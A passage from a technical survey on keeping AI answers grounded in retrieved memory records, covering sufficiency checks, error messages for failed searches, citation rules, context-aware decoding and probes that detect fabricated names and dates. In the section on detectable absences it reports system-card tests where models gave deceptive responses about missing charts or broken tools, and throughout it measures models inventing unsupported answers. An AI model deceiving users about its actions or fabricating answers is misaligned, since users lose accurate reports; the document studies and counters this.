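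The pipeline had some disadvantages in this test. Kerestecioglu and colleagues designed it for repetitive streams of events, and LongMemEval has little repetition to remove. It also had an advantage, since it could retrieve 35 items while raw retrieval could retrieve only ten. The experiment shows more clearly that discarding records reduces accuracy. When the pipeline had to shrink its store to 25,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 38.8%. On the shorter version of LongMemEval, merging related messages into summaries reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 48.4%. A much simpler measure, giving the answering model today's date and the date of each retrieved item, consistently added about ten points.

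These totals don't show how often a system invents an answer when the history contains none, because only 30 of the 500 questions test this. Wu and colleagues made those 30 by altering ordinary questions to include a false assumption, and the correct response is to say that the information is missing. A system that fabricated an answer to all 30 would lose only six percentage points overall. Kerestecioglu and colleagues sort the 500 questions into six categories, none of which is for abstention. Even a separate score would be imprecise with so few questions. A system that answered 24 of the 30 correctly would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 91%.

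### Judging sufficiency

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has some plausible answer given the information in the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

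This definition doesn't refer to the true answer, so a system can apply it to a question without being given the answer. It also means that false text can be sufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage naming CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient even if the story is false. A passage explaining that the error results from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is closely related to the question but insufficient. In an episodic store, an outdated record of a delivery date would also count as sufficient, so the system has to check first that the record is verified and valid. Contradictory text is insufficient unless it includes something that resolves the contradiction, which is consistent with the earlier advice to keep both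 dates when two conflict.

To test whether a model could assign the label, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts. They deliberately included hard cases, for example insufficient texts that mentioned a name from the question. They then gave the pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, with instructions and one worked example. The model had to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, answer each from the text, and only then label the text sufficient or insufficient. It agreed with the human label 93% of the time. About one in fifteen of the texts it accepted was insufficient, though that estimate rests on about four cases.

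They also used the human labels to see what models do with related text that lacks the answer. The table gives percentages for the 52 insufficient pairs, with the rate of wrong answers on the 63 sufficient pairs for comparison.

| Model | Correct, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 50 | 40 | 14 |
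| GPT-4o | 23 | 62 | 15 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 54 | 37 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 73 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 56 | 35 | 25 |

The models abstained at least half the time but answered 15–40% of these questions incorrectly. On three larger question sets, which Joren and colleagues labelled automatically, models tended to answer incorrectly more often than they abstained. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when information is missing.

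Related text that doesn't contain the answer may be worse than no text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers every question in the set and the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which may well be harder. Still, three emails about order 4471 give a model plenty of material for making up a plausible date.

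Training a model to recognize when the text is insufficient did not work well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, including 400 with insufficient text whose answers they replaced with "I don't know". On a set of questions that require several facts, abstentions fell from 12% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. The training was unstable and they tried only one model, but the result is a reason to check sufficiency separately instead of relying on the answering model.

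Stopping whenever the text is insufficient would lose some correct answers. On the larger sets, the leading models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient text correctly, so Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. This makes sense for a general assistant, but less sense for episodic grounding, because many of those correct answers came from the model's training or from a lucky choice between two options.

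### Corrective RAG and repeated searching

An earlier design put a check at the same point but measured something else. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) adds an evaluator to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for giving a model retrieved text to answer from. The evaluator is a fine-tuned version of T5-large, a small language model, and it gives each retrieved document a relevance score between −1 and 1. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out the rule that follows:

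- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system treats retrieval as correct. It splits the documents into short passages, filters out the irrelevant ones and joins up the rest.
- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise it treats the result as ambiguous and uses both the filtered documents and the web.

For one set of questions, the original thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower threshold is so close to the bottom of the scale that the system discards its documents only when the evaluator gives all of them almost the worst possible score.

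The evaluator is of limited use here because it scores relevance, and a relevant record may not contain enough information to answer the question. An email that discusses order 4471 at length without mentioning a date could score above 0.59 and pass as "correct". Two records that answer a question only in combination might each score poorly, because the evaluator scores each document separately. None of the three actions is to abstain, and a web search will not find what a supplier wrote in a private email.

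In the system that Rashtchian and Juan described in 2026, a model checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. It reads the question, the text and a rough draft of the answer, then identifies what is missing. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the check triggers another search using words such as "rashes". Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard RAG, but this is the company's own result for the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the sufficiency check. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how the system behaves when the missing fact isn't in any collection. A system that keeps searching needs a limit on the number of searches, after which it has to report what it couldn't find.

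### Absences that a program can detect

Ordinary software can detect with certainty that a search returned zero records, a file failed to load or a mailbox timed out, so these cases require no judgment. Error interrupts triggered by these events are the simplest kind because they don't need probabilities, sampling or a tuned threshold. They fail mainly when a programmer lets the information get lost. For example, if code catches a timeout and returns an empty string, the model receives a question and a blank space, with no sign that anything went wrong.

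OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports a test in which OpenAI removed every chart from a set of questions about scientific charts and measured how often a model's response was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 0.87 for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. When OpenAI broke the models' browsing tools, the rates were 0.61 for o3 and 0.11 for gpt-5-thinking.

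OpenAI attributes such improvements to training in which it removed important content from requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not complete the task. The tests closely resemble this training, so they may overstate how well the behavior carries over to other kinds of missing information. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable and badly posed questions, gpt-5-thinking recognized only 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3.

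The habit doesn't necessarily get stronger with each new model, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing. The card also estimates rates of deceptive behaviour in a sample of ordinary conversations, but these can't be compared with the 0.09, which comes from a different test in which an image was deleted.

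A program should therefore catch the failure before the model has to detect it, and send the model a message stating what happened, such as "The image failed to load" or "The search of the purchasing mailbox timed out after 30 seconds; no results are available." This message doesn't guarantee that the model will report the failure. If the browsing test used error codes, as the training did, then o3 misled users in most cases despite receiving an explicit signal. When an answer depends entirely on the missing input, it is safer for the program to send a fixed reply instead of having the model write one.

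An empty result and a failed search need different messages, because an empty result means that the store contains no matching record, while a failed search doesn't show whether it contains one. Deleted records need their own message too. Kerestecioglu and colleagues' design reduces a forgotten memory in stages to a "tombstone", which preserves only the fact that a memory once existed. The system can then report that it no longer has the record, instead of implying that it never had one.

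### One question, three results

On 7 October the buyer asks, "What delivery date did the supplier agree to for order 4471?" The system turns this into a search for an agreed delivery date, limited to still-valid records of messages from the supplier's sales office about order 4471. It sets no date range because the buyer didn't say when the supplier agreed.

The search returns a matching record, the email of 2 October, which says, "We can have order 4471 with you on 21 October." The sufficiency check tests whether the text identifies the order, contains a date and shows that the supplier committed to that date. All three conditions hold, so the model receives the record with its source and time. It answers that the date is 21 October, according to that email.

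**A related record without the answer.** This time the only result is an email of 30 September: "Order 4471 is now in production. We will confirm delivery shortly." It passes every filter and closely matches the query, so a system that checked only relevance might well accept it. The sufficiency check flags the missing delivery date. The system searches once more, for a later confirmation or a dispatch notice, and finds neither. It then tells the model that the record contains no delivery date. The model can still usefully reply that the supplier wrote on 30 September that the order was in production and that it would confirm delivery shortly, and that the store contains no later message with a date.

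When the search finishes and returns nothing, the program reports that, along with the sources it searched and the time they were last updated. The system may answer that it found no message from the supplier about order 4471 in the purchasing mailbox up to 08:30 on 5 October. It should not answer that the supplier has not agreed to a date, because someone may have settled the matter by telephone or in a later email.

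## Making the model keep to the retrieved record

Suppose the supplier's email of 2 October has reached the model: "We can have order 4471 with you on 21 October." The model can still answer wrongly, because every token it produces depends on its weights as well as on the text in its context window. It may ignore the email and give a typical lead time, such as three weeks. It may combine the day from the email with a wrong year from its training. It may also give the right date but add a delivery window of 8 to 10 a.m. that isn't in the email.

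In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, an early open model, a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model ignored the document and answered "Two", which had been right until 2022.

### Wrong answers with the evidence in view

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya looked for this kind of failure in a memory system in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*. They ran the 500 LongMemEval questions through an episodic retrieval system in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote the answers. Three annotators sorted the errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.91). In the omissions, the model acknowledged that it had not found the information. But confabulations occurred even when the correct answer was in the context.

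Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval can fix omissions but not confabulations. The second claim is harder to accept. Their system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, whereas the best pipeline in the original LongMemEval paper reached 72.0% on the longer version of the test. Results from such a weak system show that the failure exists but are little guide to how often it would occur in a good one. Better retrieval might also reduce confabulations by removing irrelevant text from around the answer. The LongMemEval paper does support their main point, since GPT-4o still got 13% of the questions wrong when it received only the sessions with the evidence, which is nearly the best that retrieval could do.

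Commercial products have had the same trouble with professionally curated collections. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran a preregistered test of legal research tools that retrieve text before answering. One vendor had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The 2024 tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. These rates cover the whole system, so some of the errors may have come from retrieving the wrong text, but they show that a curated collection does not guarantee accurate answers.

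### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model cites a real source and whether it reports that source correctly. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and Surani's study. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

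A judging system then checks the answers. For the first three subjects it works as follows:

1. It extracts single claims that come with a citation and samples five from each response.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, up to five times per claim, and fetches the full text, including PDFs.
3. It picks out the most relevant passages and decides whether the source exists as cited (the reference) and whether it supports the claim (the content).
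4. It counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails.

In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last three columns cover the questions about research papers.

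| Model | Average of four subjects | Any error | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 6.4 | 51.6 |

Many claims fail both checks, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference errors from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support. For Opus 4.5, web search cut these from about 45% of claims to 23%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, they barely changed, from 47% to 46%, so nearly all of its improvement came from fewer reference errors.

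One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they sometimes cited papers they hadn't read. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between the two. An episodic store can avoid the PDF problem by putting the whole record into the context, but HalluHard doesn't measure how often a model misreports a text it has in full.

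Web search did not always reduce errors. Opus 4.5 made errors in 25.7% of its programming answers without search and 29.0% with it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce errors either. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. More effort tended to produce longer answers with more claims, which created more opportunities for error.

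The judge counts a claim as a hallucination even if its source partly supports it or the only mistake is a wrong year in the citation, which raises the rates. On about 120 claims from ten responses, the judge matched the human verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 92.5% of the time. The rates leave out any claim without a citation. The averages also mix units, because a programming answer counts as one error no matter how many invented functions it contains.

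The newest models tested on HalluHard date from the end of 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports a fall in hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. Those figures come from OpenAI's own testing and can't be compared with HalluHard's rates, which depend heavily on its deliberately obscure questions. Newer models may well do better on HalluHard too, since the stronger models in each family made fewer errors.

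### Errors that return in later answers

In the three subjects that required citations, error rates rose over the course of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model conditioning on its own mistakes, which remain in the input for each new answer. In the conversations about research papers, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared later. Across the seven models they checked, the share ranged from just under 4% for Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

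Repetition on this scale probably isn't the whole explanation. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific questions, so the later questions may have been harder. In programming, where conversations tend to narrow from building something to fixing one function, error rates fell over the three turns.

A system with an episodic store is safer if it retrieves again for every question and never treats an earlier answer as a record. If the assistant wrongly said "28 October" in its first reply, that date stays in the context window, near the email that contradicts it. A program should label the reply as the model's own text, or remove it from the context once the user no longer needs it.

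### When the record and the training disagree

Keeping to the record is a good rule only if the record is more reliable than what the model learned in training. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, measured how often that holds for ordinary web pages. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions from four public datasets, with and without ten Google results for each, and compared the answers. On 19.2% of the questions, one answer was right and the other wrong. The answer based on the search results was right in 52.6% of these cases, and the answer from the model's training was right in the other 47.4%.

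With unverified web pages, always trusting the retrieved text was barely better than always ignoring it. About 70% of the passages did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, retrieval lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 44.4%, while on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it raised accuracy from 29.8% to 36.0%. In a separate test where every passage was unhelpful, retrieval lowered the model's score by more than 50 points. The sufficiency check described earlier is meant to keep such text out.

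A store of verified records should be much more reliable than Google, provided that someone has actually verified them. It also holds many private facts that models could not have learned from the public web, such as the delivery date of order 4471. Problems are more likely with subjects that training covers thinly, such as a supplier with a few old press releases. In a side experiment of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often about artworks and papers that did not exist than about obscure ones that did. They suggest that slight coverage in the training data is enough to encourage a guess.

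How a model settles a conflict also depends on how the false version is written. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, contrasts experiments that swap one name in a genuine passage with experiments that use a coherent false account written from scratch. Models readily accept the coherent account when it is the only outside text they have. A fluent, detailed and wrong record may therefore do more harm than a clumsy one.

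Huang suggests investigating a wrong answer by giving the model the verified passage directly, replacing that passage with a plausible false one, or moving the passage elsewhere in the prompt. If the model still answers wrongly when given the verified passage, retrieval was not the only problem. If the false passage leaves the answer unchanged, the model is probably answering from training. If the answer changes when the passage moves, the model is having trouble using text in some positions, and a shorter context may help.

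### Labelling the sources

Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, tries to settle such conflicts explicitly. It first prompts the model to write a short passage on what it already knows about the question, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It labels this passage "own memory" and the search results "external retrieval". The model then groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict, sets aside irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable.

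In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model generates from memory names Zachary Levi. One search result also names Levi, but four others name Jason Lee. The model assigns 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, with a note that its memory conflicts with the outside sources, and correctly answers Lee.

With Claude, the full method got 61.7% of the questions right, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval. It picked the right side in roughly 80% of the conflicts. The labels themselves seem to contribute little of this. When Wang and colleagues removed them and left everything else in place, the results were as follows:

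| Question set | With labels (%) | Without labels (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.2 | 48.1 | +2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 81.6 | 82.3 | −0.7 |
| BioASQ | 58.0 | 57.7 | +0.3 |
| PopQA | 40.5 | 39.9 | +0.6 |
| Overall | 59.2 | 58.6 | +0.6 |

An overall gain of 0.6 points is about six questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The paper attributes this comparison to Claude, but the scores with labels match the ones it reports elsewhere for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

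The experiment tested only the distinction between memory and retrieval. An episodic store can hold much more detail, for instance that a record quotes an email of 2 October and that no second source confirms it. A model may not weigh these details sensibly just because they are in the prompt. The labels are still useful, because programs and people can act on them even when the model doesn't. They also guard against false corroboration. Huang points out that several retrieved passages may all derive from one article. Similarly, three records copied from the same email are one piece of evidence.

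Astute RAG uses the model's memory as evidence, which strict episodic grounding does not allow. The passage the model generates from memory could still help detect errors. If it contradicts the record on a public fact, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to check again before answering.

### Quotations first, citations for every claim

A more direct way to tie an answer to its records is to have the model choose its evidence before it writes. For order 4471 this could work as follows:

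1. The program gives each retrieved record a number and passes it on with its source and date.
2. The model copies out the words that bear on the question: "We can have order 4471 with you on 21 October", from record 1.
3. The program checks character by character that these words occur in record 1, and rejects the quotation if they don't.
4. The model writes its answer from the accepted quotations alone, one claim to a sentence, with the record's number after each.

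No quotation now supports the invented delivery window of 8 to 10 a.m. The model could still write it, but a checker has only one short passage to compare it with. Huang describes this as the main advantage of choosing the passages first, since each sentence can be traced to its source, which makes later verification easier. However, a fact the model fails to select can't appear in the answer. The model also has less freedom to combine records, which matters more for a summary of a long dispute than for a delivery date.

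An exact quotation can mislead too. If the supplier had written "We can have order 4471 with you on 21 October if customs clears it by the 14th", quoting only the words before "if" would pass the character check but leave out the condition. Requiring the model to quote complete sentences prevents this, but the model could still leave out a condition that the supplier put in the next paragraph.

Citations alone are a weaker safeguard. Every model in HalluHard had to cite its sources as it wrote, and the error rates above are for cited claims. With a closed store, a program can also compare each cited record number with the list of retrieved records and reject any that isn't on it. This eliminates references to nonexistent records, which web search reduced but did not eliminate. It doesn't catch content errors, which were the larger share of errors in HalluHard.

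According to Huang, checking the content means judging separately whether the cited material covers the whole statement and whether each citation contributes any support. "The supplier agreed to 21 October and will pay for unloading" might have a citation that supports only its first half. Splitting it into two sentences, each with its own citation, makes the missing support for the second half easier to see.

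### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues intervene earlier, in the choice of each token. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. It then favours the tokens that the document made more likely. The next token y is drawn from

softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x, y₍<t₎) − α · logit(y | x, y₍<t₎)]

Here c is the document, x is the question and y₍<t₎ is the answer so far. A logit is the raw score the model gives to a candidate token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and when it is zero the method is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicted the model's training.

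The World Cup question shows the arithmetic, with invented scores and only two candidate answers:

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the document | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Score with the document | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Adjusted score (α = 1) | 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 2.8 − 2.0 = 3.6 |

The document has raised the probability of "Three", but ordinary decoding still gives "Two" a probability of 55%. After the adjustment, "Three" has a probability of 83%.

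On Natural Questions with the correct document supplied, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%. On a test that asks for familiar proverbs with unfamiliar endings, such as "Better late than early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. But the larger version of FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on Natural Questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on that dataset. All these models are from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may attend to documents better without the method.

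The method needs the scores of the candidate tokens, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide, and it adds a second prediction at every step. Huang warns that contrasts of this kind can promote a token to which the model assigns a low probability, because the token's score without the document is extremely low. Restricting the choice to tokens that are reasonably likely before the contrast prevents this. A related method, contrastive decoding with abstention, adds a third prediction from a prompt that tells the model to abstain, so the model can decline to answer when neither the document nor its training is usable. The weights this method gives the predictions reflect the model's confidence and don't establish that either source is true.

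### Faithfulness to a wrong record

Shi and colleagues also used NQ-Swap, a test that gives the model a question and a supporting document in which a random name has replaced the right answer. The model scores a point for giving the planted name. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is a gain in faithfulness to the document, but every answer that scores a point is factually wrong.

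The same thing can happen in an episodic store without sabotage. Suppose the store contains a note from 2021 that says Argentina has won two World Cups, which was true at the time, and nobody has marked it as out of date. A user asks how many the country had won by the end of 2022. A newer model has learned the right answer, so the columns of the table change places, but the formula and the numbers stay the same. "Three" now has the higher score without the record, and the record shifts the model towards "Two". Ordinary decoding gives the correct answer with a probability of 55%, while context-aware decoding gives the wrong one with a probability of 83%. Huang makes the general point with a passage that contains a wrong date, which may be the token that depends most on the passage.

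The other remedies have the same weakness. The model can quote the note of 2021 exactly, cite it correctly, label its source and still answer "Two". A gate that compares the answer only with the supplied record will also let that answer through. With private facts, the model has no conflicting memory that might lower its confidence in the record. If a clerk typed "12 October" into the record of order 4471 when the email gave the date as the 21st, a system that follows the record perfectly will report the 12th every time.

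A system can limit the damage from an outdated record by stating in its answer what the record is and when it dates from. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. The name is the wrong answer to "Who holds the office today?" but the right answer to "Who holds it according to this document?" Similarly, "According to a note from 2021, Argentina had won two World Cups" is faithful to the record and correct, and it lets the reader see that the count may be out of date.

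## Detecting a fabrication while the text is being written

A model that has the supplier's email in its context window may still add a delivery time of 8 to 10 a.m. that the email doesn't mention. To stop that sentence before the buyer reads it, an error interrupt needs a detector that estimates how likely a token, a claim or a whole answer is to be unsupported. The detector has to estimate this because invented content has no definite sign, whereas ordinary software can recognise a failed search or a missing file with certainty. There are four main kinds of detector.

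| Detector | What it reads | Earliest it can fire | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | The model's probabilities for the next token | At each token | Access to those probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to the same question | After the model has written the extra answers | Repeated runs of the model |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | At each token | Access to the activations, and labelled examples |
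| Checking model | A finished claim and the records | After each complete claim | A second model and evidence to check against |

### Token probability and entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the tokens it could write next:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. A simpler score uses only the probability of the token that the program picked. Both require almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

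These scores mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model that has the right date may still split probability between "on 21 October" and "on the 21st", which raises the entropy even though the date is not in doubt. It can also assign high probability to an invented date. In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, token probabilities only weakly indicated whether an answer was correct.

### Agreement between samples

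If a model invents a delivery date, it may well invent a different one when asked again. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this disagreement while ignoring differences in wording. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model without any record of order 4471 answers the question about its delivery date ten times. Six answers give 21 October in various wordings, three give 28 October and one gives 4 November. The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so with natural logarithms the semantic entropy is

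−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same date would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different dates would give 2.30. If the system compared exact sentences instead, ten different wordings of the same date would also give 2.30.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used GPT-4.1 to group the answers. It linked two answers if each implied the other, and each set of linked answers became a group. To apply the method to a long text, they cut the text just before a name or date, sampled ten continuations and compared them. An interrupt could use this method mid-answer, but generation would have to pause at every name or date while the model wrote ten continuations and a second model compared up to 45 pairs.

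Disagreement between continuations is also harder to interpret in long text. After "She also won", ten continuations might name ten different prizes that the person really won. This may help explain why the method does better on short questions. *FLaG* (2026) reports that semantic entropy performs well on particular datasets but doesn't outperform other methods on average.

### Probes and checking models

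A probe looks for patterns in the activations that accompanied fabrications in its training examples. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives token i the score

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for that token, and w is an equally long list of weights learned in training. The probe multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products and adds a constant b, which is also learned in training. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, totals of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The probe does much less computation than the model, so the score is ready almost as soon as the token is.

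A checking model splits the answer into claims and compares each one with evidence, without needing access to the internals of the model that wrote it. Checking general knowledge this way can be slow because a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches. A system with an episodic store has already retrieved the records, so the checker only has to read them. But the checker can't judge a claim until the model has finished writing it, and by then a system that displays text as it is generated would already have shown the claim to the user.

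### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Suppose an answer contains eight names and dates, three of them fabricated. A detector scores the fabricated ones 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the supported ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The interrupt fires on any score above 0.5.

- Recall is the share of fabrications that the detector catches. It catches two of the three, or 67%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of supported items that it flags. It flags one of the five, or 20%.
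- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication scores higher than a randomly chosen supported item. There are 15 such pairs, and the fabrication scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 0.87.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. But an interrupt needs a threshold, so researchers often also report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 10%.

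### Training a probe to find invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues set out to detect fabrications in long answers as the model writes them. They concentrated on what they call entities, which include names, dates, figures and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, while a claim may spread over a whole sentence. They built the training data as follows:

1. They wrote or collected prompts that call for many specific details, such as questions about court cases, famous people and research topics, and had the model answer at length.
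2. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, picked out the entities and looked for evidence on each.
3. It labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted both of the last two as fabricated.
4. They gave every token in an entity that entity's label and trained the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

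Only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002". Training therefore began by scoring every token and gradually shifted its emphasis to the highest-scoring token in each entity. In testing, an entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

A second version of the probe used adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the layers below it. Adapters improve detection but also change what the model writes. Without a penalty for such changes, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B's answers won only 36% of comparisons with the original model's, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues then penalised the adapters during training for changing the model's token probabilities. This raised the win rate to 53% and the test score to 71.2%, while the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

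The table shows the main results for Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

| Test | AUC, token entropy | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, probe with adapters | Recall at 10% false alarms, probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
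| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On LongFact, at the same false-alarm rate, the linear probe caught 65% of the fabricated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%. In an answer with ten fabricated entities and thirty supported ones, the best probe would typically catch seven of the fabrications and raise three false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. When they tried stopping answers on the probe's signal, they lost about half of the correct answers.

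The TriviaQA results probably overstate how well every detector works. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases. Even so, token entropy had a higher AUC than the linear probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.94 against 0.92).

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of data to train a multilayer probe on Qwen2.5-7B. They report an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe, but recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. These results need an independent check because the reported accuracy figures for LongFact are identical to the AUC figures, which would be very unlikely by chance, and because Obeso and colleagues had measured an AUC of only 0.84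 for a linear probe on the same model.

### How good the labels are

To check Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues rephrased passages from Wikipedia and planted 904 errors in 100 of them. Claude found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unaltered text. In a separate check of 50 entities, a person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels. With so few entities, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%.

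Claude correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, so the 175 it missed must have been ones it never picked out. The AUC figures cover only the entities that Claude picked out, so they would leave out any real fabrications it overlooked in the same way.

They also leave out false alarms on the ordinary words between entities, where an interrupt that checks every token could also fire. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating recall and precision (the share of flagged tokens that are fabricated) over all the tokens in an answer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instead trains one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to judge whether it is fabricated.

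Claude labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well partly by learning Claude's mistakes. When Claude Opus 4 labelled a sample of the test answers instead, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger Llama. The results therefore don't depend on one labeller, but both labellers come from the same company and may make many of the same errors.

The labels also limit what the probe can do for an episodic store. "Fabricated" means that a web search didn't support the entity. The web has nothing on order 4471, so this procedure would label even the correct delivery date "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues say that their method doesn't explicitly target text that contradicts a supplied source. It may also miss false relationships between real things, such as a claim that a real scientist belonged to a real academy that never elected her.

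### Whether a probe works on new text

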